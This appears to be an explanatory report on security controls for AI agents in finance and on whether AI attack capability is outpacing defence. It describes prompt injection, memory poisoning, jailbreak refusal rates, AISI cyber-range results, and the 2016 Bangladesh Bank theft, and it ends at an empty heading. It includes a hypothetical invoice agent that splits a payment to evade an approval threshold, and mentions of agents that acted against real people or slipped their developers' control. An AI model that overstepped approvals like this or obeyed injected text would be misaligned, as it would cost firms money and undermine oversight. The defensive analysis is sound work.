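# Security controls for AI agents and the risk of AI-enabled financial attacks and covert operations

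## AI agents, their security controls and what they protect in finance

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment interface. Banks, insurers and other companies have begun to give agents work that involves money or confidential records, such as investigating suspected fraud, writing software or paying bills. Security controls are the technical barriers and working rules that limit what an agent can do, what outsiders can do to it or through it, and how much damage results when something goes wrong. They guard against theft, disruption and covert operations. A covert operation conceals its sponsor or true purpose, as when a foreign intelligence service secretly enters a bank's systems.

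Agents are already common in finance, though many are still on trial. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of surveyed financial firms were actively adopting them, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Financial technology start-ups, which made up 203 of the 352 firms, were ahead of traditional institutions, at 57% against 45%. The fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Today's *Financial sector AI adoption 81 percent profitability driven by maturity and investment*. "Actively adopting" is a generous label, since more than half of those firms were only running pilots. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), from Cambridge Judge Business School, the centre's own university department, described the same 52% as "already experimenting". The figure also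 doesn't show how many of these agents can move money. Probably far fewer can, since four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office functions.

### How an agent works

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to read supplier e-mails and pay invoices. The agent makes 1,000 payments a month averaging €4,000, or about €4 million in total, from an account that holds €10 million. Its largest routine payment is €60,000.

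The agent consists of a central model, tools, a memory and credentials. The model may be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. This agent's tools open the mailbox, look up purchase orders and submit payments. Its memory holds the record of the current task and sometimes notes from earlier ones. Its credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity or carry permission. The bank accepts the agent's payments because the agent presents a valid credential.

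These parts work in a loop. A program around the model gives it the goal, the record so far and the list of tools. The model writes out a next step, such as a request to open the newest e-mail. The program carries out the request with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the record, which the model then uses to write the following step. For one invoice, the steps might be to read the amount and account number, compare them with the purchase order, submit the payment and file a note. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, points out in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that longer tasks can run to hundreds of steps, with a chance of error at each. The Board put these non-binding proposals out for consultation in June 2026.

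A chatbot may run the same model as an AI agent, but it gives its text to a person, who would have to act on a misread invoice before any money moved. Conventional payment software acts by itself, but a programmer fixed its steps in advance, and it handles an e-mail only as data. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, based on what it has just read, and its model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. This lets the agent handle invoices in widely varying layouts, but it also makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text or other content, placed where an agent will read it, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

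Still, nothing the model writes has any effect until another system acts on it, and defenders can intervene at that point without relying on the model to behave well. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program inside it can reach or change. An egress control is a rule, applied from outside the sandbox, that limits which network destinations the program may contact. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may read, change or do something. Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A server-side limit is a ceiling that the agent cannot change, enforced by the system that executes the action, which for the invoice agent is the bank.

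Some agents can propose actions but not take them. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank whose agent continuously watches for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to detect them. The agent has a lot of influence, having contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. But unlike the invoice agent, which can make payments, it can't put its proposals into effect, because the bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule first.

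### Three routes to harm

What separates the three routes is who is doing the steering. The cases below are invented.

An attacker-operated agent is one that a criminal or a state runs to do harm. Suppose a gang's agent studies a company's suppliers, writes to an accounts clerk posing as one of them, and follows up with a phone call in a cloned voice. The company cannot cut this agent's permissions, because it never granted any. It is better protected if its clerks confirm new bank details by calling a phone number already on file, and if its systems are hard to break into. The Financial Stability Board lists as risks both this kind of impersonation and models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, including zero-day vulnerabilities, for which no fix exists when attackers learn of them.

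A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that an outsider has steered into acting for the outsider. For example, an invoice agent may treat a passage in an incoming e-mail as an order to pay a different account. It submits the payment with the company's valid credentials, and the bank's identity check passes because the payment does come from the company's agent. The company can do much to prevent this by restricting which actions incoming text can trigger and which accounts the agent may pay. The Board also warns of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious data in an agent's knowledge base to influence its behaviour over time. The fraudulent payment may then occur long after the e-mail that caused it.

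An agent can exceed its authority with no outsider steering it. Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. One invoice needs approval from a manager who is on holiday, so the agent splits it into two payments that each fall below the approval threshold. A server-side limit on the total paid to one supplier could have caught this, but a filter on incoming mail would not have, since nothing hostile came in. Jake Williams, an analyst at the research firm IANS, told Scripps News that a "rogue" agent need not be malicious and may be doing its task in a way its developer never anticipated. In the broadcaster's report, T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, asked for clear limits, a way to stop the agent and a record of what it did.

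A control that works well on one route can be useless on another. Minimizing the invoice agent's payment rights limits what a hijacker, or the agent acting on its own, can do with them, but it does not protect against the gang phoning the clerk. Securing its own agents therefore protects a firm from only part of the danger that agents pose to it.

### The path of a payment

The cost of a bad payment depends heavily on when somebody notices it. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook* (2024) sets out the steps of an ordinary euro transfer in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), and the invoice agent's payments would follow those steps.

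| Stage | What happens | What can still stop the payment or bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent sends the company's bank an amount and an account number | The company withholds approval |
| Bank's checks | The bank checks that the instruction is authentic and the account number plausible, then debits the company | The bank rejects the instruction |
| Messaging and clearing | The bank sends the instruction on through a clearing and settlement system | A rejection, or a recall that cancels the payment |
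| Settlement | Money passes between the two banks | A return, if the supplier's bank cannot credit the account; otherwise a recall |
| Credit | The supplier's bank credits the supplier | A recall, if the money is still there and the other conditions hold |

The early stages of a payment move messages, and the money follows later. Wilse-Samson calls a payment instruction "a promise to pay" in *Payments Infrastructure*. The Reserve Bank of Australia defines SWIFT as a co-operative that runs a network for exchanging financial messages. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines clearing as transmitting, reconciling and sometimes confirming transactions before settlement. It describes final settlement as irrevocable and unconditional, and as "a legally defined moment". Settlement finality is the point after which a payment or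 trade cannot legally be reversed.

The timing of that moment depends on the system. Real-time gross settlement settles each payment individually, immediately and in full. Deferred net settlement offsets payments against one another and settles the balances at the end of a set cycle, which leaves some time to catch a mistake if the system's rules allow payments to be withdrawn.

An ordinary SEPA transfer must reach the supplier's bank within one banking business day, but instant transfers allow only seconds. *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates* (2025), from the banking software company Mambu, sums up their new timetable as a "5s/7s/9s rule". No human reviewer works that fast, so any human check on an instant payment has to come before the agent sends it.

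After settlement, the company needs other parties' help to get its money back. A return covers only cases such as a wrong or closed account, and the supplier's bank must send it within three banking business days. A recall is a request from the company's bank for the money back, which the European Payments Council allows only for a duplicate payment, a technical error or fraud. The company's bank can make only one attempt, within ten banking business days for a duplicate or technical error, or 13 months for fraud. The receiving bank then has 15 banking business days to answer. It rejects the recall if the account is empty or closed, or if the account holder refuses or does not reply. A thief can therefore defeat a recall by promptly moving the money to another account.

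An agent can also exceed its authority by paying a genuine supplier too early or too much. There may then be no fraud or technical fault, so the company's bank can decline to send a recall. The company is left with a weaker kind of request, under which the supplier must consent to repayment. An honest supplier will often agree, but the company would be relying on the supplier's goodwill rather than on the safeguard it expected.

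### The suppliers that banks share

This path depends on critical third parties, which are outside suppliers, such as cloud providers, whose failure would disrupt many financial firms at once. In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury first designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026 (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and the payments company Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 17 November 2026). The European Union's list has 19 names, including Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Equinix and Bloomberg (ESMA, *List of designated CTPPs*, 2025).

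Neither list includes SWIFT or OpenAI. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* describes an EU exemption for suppliers already under central bank oversight, which is probably why SWIFT is not on the EU list. OpenAI is missing even though 76% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used its models. Some of these firms may use the models through a listed cloud company, but a fault in the model itself would still affect them.

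Official oversight of "critical" suppliers in the United Kingdom also covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, and financial firms remain responsible for the risks their suppliers bring, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). A bank therefore still needs its own precautions when it uses a supplier on the list.

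### What counts as adequate

Whether the invoice agent's controls are adequate depends on the controls themselves and on what an attacker can do, what the agent can reach, and how much loss the firm and the financial system can bear. The controls are adequate if both could bear the worst loss that a capable attacker could plausibly cause through the agent. Where no attacker is involved, the same test applies to the worst loss the agent could plausibly cause on its own.

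In the example, the agent needs to make about €4 million in payments a month, each of at most €60,000. If its credential gives it access to the whole account, it can move €10 million, or two and a half months of normal spending. A company that could survive losing €60,000 but not €10 million is inadequately protected, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

The Financial Stability Board defines risk appetite as the total level and types of risk a firm is willing to assume to meet its objectives, and risk tolerance as the boundaries of specific risks it can take or withstand. It urges boards of directors to consider AI when they set both. A firm can turn a tolerance into a control by requiring human approval for transactions above a threshold, a measure that TechCentral (2026) highlighted in its coverage of the consultation. Both terms, however, describe what one firm can withstand. A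 hundred banks might each survive a day without payments, but the damage could be serious if a shared supplier caused them all to lose payments on the same day. The definition has to include the financial system because no single bank's risk tolerance covers that loss.

A control can therefore become inadequate without changing. Suppose the company installs security fixes once a month. This is sensible as long as attackers need longer than that to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack. But the Financial Stability Board warns that advanced models "significantly compress the timeline from vulnerability discovery to exploitation", which makes the same schedule less protective. A control can also become inadequate if the company connects its agent to a second bank account, or if a bad year shrinks the reserves that would have covered a loss. Conversely, a mediocre filter on incoming mail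 may be adequate for an agent that can only draft payments for a clerk to release.

A firm can look up what its agent can access and decide, at least roughly, what losses it could bear. It can only estimate attackers' capability, using past incidents, tests of AI models and threat-led penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a firm's live systems, modelled on the methods of real attackers. Those estimates soon become outdated, so a finding that an agent's controls are adequate should be dated, and the firm should treat it as lapsed once attackers' tools or the agent's permissions have changed.

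## Whether attack capability is outrunning defence

How soon such a finding goes out of date depends on how fast attackers' tools improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked the models' hacking ability since 2023 and found rapid growth. Measurements of defence are much less complete, so the common claim that defence is falling behind rests partly on inference.

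### Attack capability in tests

AISI's simplest tests are self-contained tasks, such as exploiting a weakness in a single website. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

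In November 2025 AISI estimated that frontier models' horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The 4.7-month estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI derived a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

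Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (announced in April 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then outpaced both estimates. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which should have taken almost two years at the February pace, but Mythos Preview came only about six months after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, because six tasks are a small sample and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its day at this work. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark a faster trend or a one-off jump. Its tasks have also become too easy to measure the models properly. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and without that limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

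A real attack links many such tasks. To test whether models can do this, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with four subnetworks and about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network, so the exercise doesn't test whether it can break in. Two later simulations are Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system, and the much harder Zero Energy.

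| Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first results | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later results | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
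| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The small differences in the table mean little. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three or fewer times in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in another quarter. GPT-5.5's move from two successes in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to three in AISI's later account could easily be chance. The number of steps completed is more informative. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

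The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had been given access, but that the test could not show how it would perform against good defences.

Zero Energy came closer to answering that. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had planted a route to full control in The Last Ones but did not plant one in Zero Energy. AISI spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate corporate, management and research zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators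 and automated protection on its computers. AISI gave the models a single objective, to gain administrative control of the research zone, and did not tell them how to do it.

Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that both models solved the simulation in every run except one, which an unrelated fault cut short. This is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about 3% of the time. The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours, which was probably its fastest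 run.

The test still favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security team, human or AI, monitored the network or responded to the attacks. The computers lacked the latest software fixes, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A network configuration mistake let the models reach internal services from the start. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. AISI nonetheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve on them. It kept the models off the internet throughout. It had tightened its controls after agents in an earlier test acted against real people, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment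 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

Models have also found flaws in software in real-world use. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems. Anthropic says the model can also turn zero-day vulnerabilities into working exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw). The count doesn't show how many of these flaws an attacker could use against a particular bank, which may not run the affected software or may protect it with other controls.

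OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra is more direct evidence about real systems. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, and in September it released the model under the Critical rating. Because the rating partly reflects caution, it is weaker evidence than a demonstrated attack.

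*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra solved none at the hardest level, which Irregular calls Elite.

Criminals who use the public version also have to get past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. But if each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to those it considers risky, which should stop some persistent users before they succeed.

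### Patching, spread and outages

A fair comparison would also consider how long flaws stay unfixed, how many fixes organisations must install, how fast intruders spread and how much damage hurried fixes do. The figures on defence are incomplete, and several come from companies that sell security products.

Officials mostly offer targets for patching time. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which responds to the Zero Energy results, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within hours, not days. The company with the invoice agent installs fixes once a month, so a new fix waits 15 days on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would fit into that wait 23 times. An attacker would still need a way in and a suitable flaw, but would have plenty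 of time to look for both.

The company also can't install a fix that its supplier hasn't written. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, an AI model wrote an exploit for Microsoft Exchange, a widely used e-mail server, under a researcher's direction. In The CyberWire's podcast *What do AI-driven 'bank heist' attacks mean for defenders?* (13 August 2026), Johnny Hand of the security vendor TrendAI said that Microsoft had still not patched the flaw. A single case can't show how long patches usually take, and Hand stressed that the model had needed an expert to guide it. The case does show that finding a flaw faster is of limited use if repairing it takes as long as before.

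The number of fixes matters as much as the speed of installing them. If a bank can test and install 200 fixes a month and 300 arrive, its backlog grows by 100 a month and reaches 1,200 after a year, even if its staff handle each fix promptly. Staff can put the most dangerous flaws first, but only if they know which ones attackers are likely to use.

Installing fixes faster is also risky, because any update can break a system that was working. To take an invented figure, if each update had a 1% chance of stopping a bank's payments, 12 updates a year would give an 11% chance of at least one outage, and 240 would give a 91% chance. A bank therefore can't simply skip its tests to meet a deadline of hours. Installing updates in stages helps, because a bad one then reaches only a few machines before somebody notices. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as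 AI borrowing surges* that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to warn financial institutions against relying on a single provider, but they do not attribute the outages to hurried patching.

AISI's simulations again provide the best figures for the time from break-in to spread. On Zero Energy, the model took a median of 15.4 hours to get from a foothold to control of the research zone, including time spent on experiments and building tools. In the podcast, Tom Kellermann, who leads AI security and threat research at TrendAI, gave a much shorter figure for a different task. He described a Russian actor who bypassed the safeguards of Gemini, Google's AI model, and used it to set up new control channels within six minutes. Intruders use such channels to send commands to computers they have already entered. If Kellermann is right, defenders who cut one channel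 may gain only minutes. But his is a vendor's account of a single attacker, and it doesn't show how fast the attacker reached new machines.

### Who says that defence is behind

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned about frontier AI alongside the risk of a disorderly fall in markets. Infosecurity Magazine quotes his view that frontier AI may materially "alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across the system because so many firms depend on the same suppliers. He told firms to expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and warned of operational trouble if their procedures for changing, testing and restoring systems could not adapt. He also saw significant opportunities for defence. The letter gives a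 supervisor's judgement of where a risk is heading, and the evidence supports saying only that these effects may occur.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is firmer, judging that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly". It cites more sophisticated agents, better open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and recent incidents in which developers struggled to control their agents. These are good reasons to think that the threat has grown, but they don't establish that banks' defences have grown more slowly. The letter and the report also aren't fully independent warnings, since Bailey leads both institutions.

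In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, forecast in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", and expected the models to help defence over time. Zero Energy supports the attack half of that forecast within six months. The agencies may have secret evidence for the rest, but outsiders can't examine it. The NCSC is the British member of the Five Eyes group and helped to review Zero Energy, so its warnings aren't fully independent of those from AISI and the Five Eyes.

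In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributed the lag to years of "tech on the cheap", which left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover old weaknesses. On this account, the gap existed before the new models, which have made it more dangerous. An organisation can close much of the gap with familiar measures such as replacing obsolete systems and protecting administrators' accounts.

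Security chiefs in the financial sector report growing pressure, although the evidence is thin. TrendAI surveyed 46 of them for its *Modern Bank Heist 2026* report. Almost 90% said AI-enabled attacks had increased over the year, 67% had faced intruders who fought back during an investigation, and 41% had suffered destructive attacks. About half had no increase in their security budget.

With 46 respondents, the margin of error on the 67% figure is about 14 percentage points either way, even if TrendAI chose them at random. Security chiefs often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, since a well-written fraudulent e-mail looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. TrendAI also sells the kind of AI-driven defence that its spokesmen recommend. The budget figure is the most reliable of the four, because security chiefs know their budgets. It suggests that many financial firms have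 kept their security budgets flat while the threat has changed.

### Anthropic's delay and its 18,000 fixes

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed work on its next frontier model to improve security. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that pre-training, the first main stage of building the model, would start in January instead of November. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and to align the model better with human values. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

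In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) describes the same six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. The accounts probably combine separate decisions. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently paused some releases until its tools for detecting misuse improved, and limited its staff's use of another model while testing continued.

A leading AI company thus judged its security inadequate for the model it was about to train, and accepted a costly delay. This is stronger evidence that defence is lagging than a warning to others would be. But it concerns only one company's readiness for one future model, and banks have different systems to protect.

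In the same statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He called the scale representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many flaws existed and what share of them the search detected. A search that detects 90% of 20,000 flaws would find 18,000 and miss 2,000, while one that detects 10% of 180,000 flaws would also find 18,000 but miss 162,000.

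A high count can therefore reflect weak systems, good detection or both. Anthropic's probably reflects both, since the flaws existed and the company credits AI with revealing so many. The total also combines flaws of unknown severity, which could range from one that would have given an intruder the model weights to an outdated component that no outsider could reach. Amodei's claim about the rest of the industry needs independent support, because Anthropic sells models that can do this kind of search.

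A second search of the same systems would help separate the explanations. If two independent searches find A and B flaws, with C in common, the total is roughly A × B / C. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. Suppose one search finds 1,000 flaws and another finds 900. If 600 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,500, and about 200 remain undiscovered. If only 90 appear in both, the estimate rises to 10,000, with more than 8,000 undiscovered. Two similar AI models may miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so the second search should use different tools or human experts.

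### Why defenders might keep up

Optimists about defence start from the fact that the companies that build frontier models can let defenders use them first. Tidy reported in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, restricting access so that governments, technology companies and banks could secure their systems. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, told Tidy that such tools could be a "net positive" for security. His agency's later criticism of British organisations is consistent with this, because it concerns whether they make the necessary repairs.

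Defenders have other advantages. A bank can give a model its source code, system settings and records, much of which an outside attacker would have to discover. It can also search openly and repeatedly, whereas an intruder has to avoid notice. AISI tried this on a test version of its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff and a range of frontier models found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, on joint work with the NCSC, describes using AI to detect and investigate threats and to automate the response. Kellermann said that financial institutions already use agents for some of this work.

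Early access to frontier models gives defenders only a short head start. Haigh, citing AISI, estimated that open-weight models catch up with frontier ones in four to six months, and expected open models to have hacking ability comparable to Astra's during 2027. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private computers doesn't have to get past a developer's refusals or account monitoring. Early access therefore helps a bank that can find, test and install fixes within a few months much more than one that needs two years to replace an old payment system.

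Another argument is that success in simulations may not carry over to defended networks. No one was monitoring Zero Energy, whereas a company's security team would have many chances to notice an agent that worked inside its network for 15.4 hours. If the team had a 5% chance of detecting the agent in any given hour, the agent would stay hidden for the whole period in about 45% of attempts. If better monitoring raised the hourly chance to 20%, that would fall to about 3%. On these assumptions, competent monitoring would defeat most attacks, even by a model that succeeded in every unmonitored run.

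Faster attacks are also more likely to stay hidden. With a 5% chance of detection each hour, an agent that took 42.6 hours, as GPT-6 Astra did, would go undetected in 11% of attempts. The drop to 15.4 hours roughly quadruples that chance. In practice, the hourly chance of detection would vary. If alarms carried a penalty, an agent might work more quietly, or fail because it had to work quietly. AISI's tests have not yet shown which would happen.

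Haigh said the Zero Energy results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Real networks have more people watching them, but they also have more forgotten computers and careless users.

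Records of actual attacks partly support the optimists. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the NCSC's figures for the year to 31 August 2026. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with one of four familiar methods, all of which known precautions work against: exploiting a public-facing application, deceiving someone with a fraudulent message, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote-access service.

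This evidence has two gaps. The category of exploited applications doesn't distinguish zero-day vulnerabilities that AI discovered from old flaws that nobody had fixed, and the year covered ended just before OpenAI released Astra. Attackers have begun to use AI on important targets. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a translated e-mail to an autonomous break-in.

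The most hopeful argument is that software contains a limited number of flaws. Once a supplier fixes a flaw, it is gone for everyone who installs the fix, so a wave of discoveries could leave software safer than before. The alarming number of flaws found in 2026 would then be temporary, as old mistakes are cleared out. This holds only if flaws are fixed faster than new ones are introduced. Programmers constantly write new code, increasingly with AI, and some old systems can't be patched at all.

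In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, argues that if both sides can find flaws with comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something. Its examples include insider threats and operations that combine hacking with physical equipment. A bank with nearly flawless software could therefore still be vulnerable to a bribed employee.

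On present evidence, attack capability has outrun the defences of organisations that patch slowly or do not monitor their networks. The tests don't show this for organisations that patch quickly and monitor well. Many financial firms probably fall in between, and firms that share a supplier depend partly on how quickly that supplier fixes security flaws.

### Evidence that would decide the question

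The most useful experiment would be to repeat Zero Energy with a competent security team on duty and the missing protections switched on. AISI has said it will build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response, and that the next version of Zero Energy will test models from starting points both outside and inside the network. The results should include how often the team detected the agent, how long detection took and what the agent had reached by then. If the models still succeeded in most runs, the optimists' argument from defended networks would fail. The worst fears would apply mainly to organisations without such teams if the team usually stopped the models early.

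Supervisors could collect equivalent figures from real firms. For each serious flaw, they would need to know when a fix became available, when the firm installed it and when the first known attack exploited the flaw. If the share of flaws exploited before firms installed the fix fell, defence would be gaining, even if the total number of flaws rose. Averages could mislead, because a few slow firms or one slow supplier might account for most of the danger. Supervisors should also count the outages that updates cause, because a firm that appears more secure may have made its services less reliable.

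Searching the same software repeatedly with better models would test the claim that flaws are running out. If each new model finds fewer serious flaws, and different tools increasingly find the same ones, few probably remain. If each new model finds thousands more flaws in code that its predecessor had already searched, many still remain, and attackers with the new model can find them too.

Incident reports would have to distinguish attacks in which AI found an unknown flaw or ran several stages by itself from those in which it only polished a message. If the NCSC's next annual figures again run from September to August, they will be the first to cover a full year with Astra in use, and may include some months in which criminals could download something similar.

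## Theft and payment fraud

A large theft has four stages: the thief gains access or trust, obtains the authority to pay, sends the money and moves it beyond recovery. Breaking into a bank's network earns the thief nothing unless the later stages also succeed. AI has made the early stages much cheaper, but thieves still lose a lot of money in the last stage.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves ordered transfers of about $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In a criminal complaint made public in 2018, the US Department of Justice blamed hackers working for North Korea. The theft predates today's AI, so it shows which stages were hard for skilled people working without it.

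The thieves gained access about a year before the theft by e-mailing bank staff fake job applications. A language model can now write such e-mails in fluent Bengali or English for almost nothing. AISI's simulations suggest that an agent could also cut the work inside a poorly monitored network from months to hours, though an alert security team would still be a serious obstacle.

The thieves obtained authority to pay by gaining access to the computers that sent the bank's SWIFT messages and using employees' credentials, so the orders that reached New York looked authentic. AI might help a thief work out an unfamiliar bank's payment procedures from its internal documents, though this is conjecture. AI is much less useful against a control the thief can't reach, such as a second approver who confirms each payment on a separate system.

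The thieves sent 35 orders on a Thursday evening, just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and tampered with software that would have shown staff what had happened. The New York Fed carried out five orders, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30, partly because the word "Jupiter" in the address of a Manila bank branch matched a name on a sanctions list. Another bank questioned a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka because the order misspelled "foundation", and that money was returned. A language model would probably have caught the spelling mistake and could have compared the orders with public sanctions lists, so the next bank may not be as lucky. But with a model's help, it would still be unusual for a central bank to send huge sums to private individuals, and a paying bank can check for that.

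The remaining $81 million reached Manila accounts that accomplices had opened under false names nine months earlier. It then passed through a money transfer company into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not cover at the time. About $15 million was recovered, so the thieves kept roughly 7% of the total they had tried to transfer.

The last stage of a theft, moving the money, still requires people, such as money mules, whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. WLTV's *Phone scams target parishes*, which does not mention AI, describes an Italian gang that used mules in more than 250 phone frauds. One woman made hundreds of calls a day to priests and convents, demanding that they repay public funds they had never received. Sometimes she called again in a disguised voice, posing as an employee of the victim's bank. More than 40 mules received the money and quickly withdrew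 it as cash, and the operatives around Syracuse typically kept half.

A voice model could replace the woman on the phone and make far more calls. The gang would then need more accounts, more cash withdrawals and more accomplices, any of whom might lead the police to the rest. In this case the Italian post office supplied footage from its cash machines and blocked some cards before anyone could withdraw the money on them.

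### Cloned voices and the Fideuram fraud

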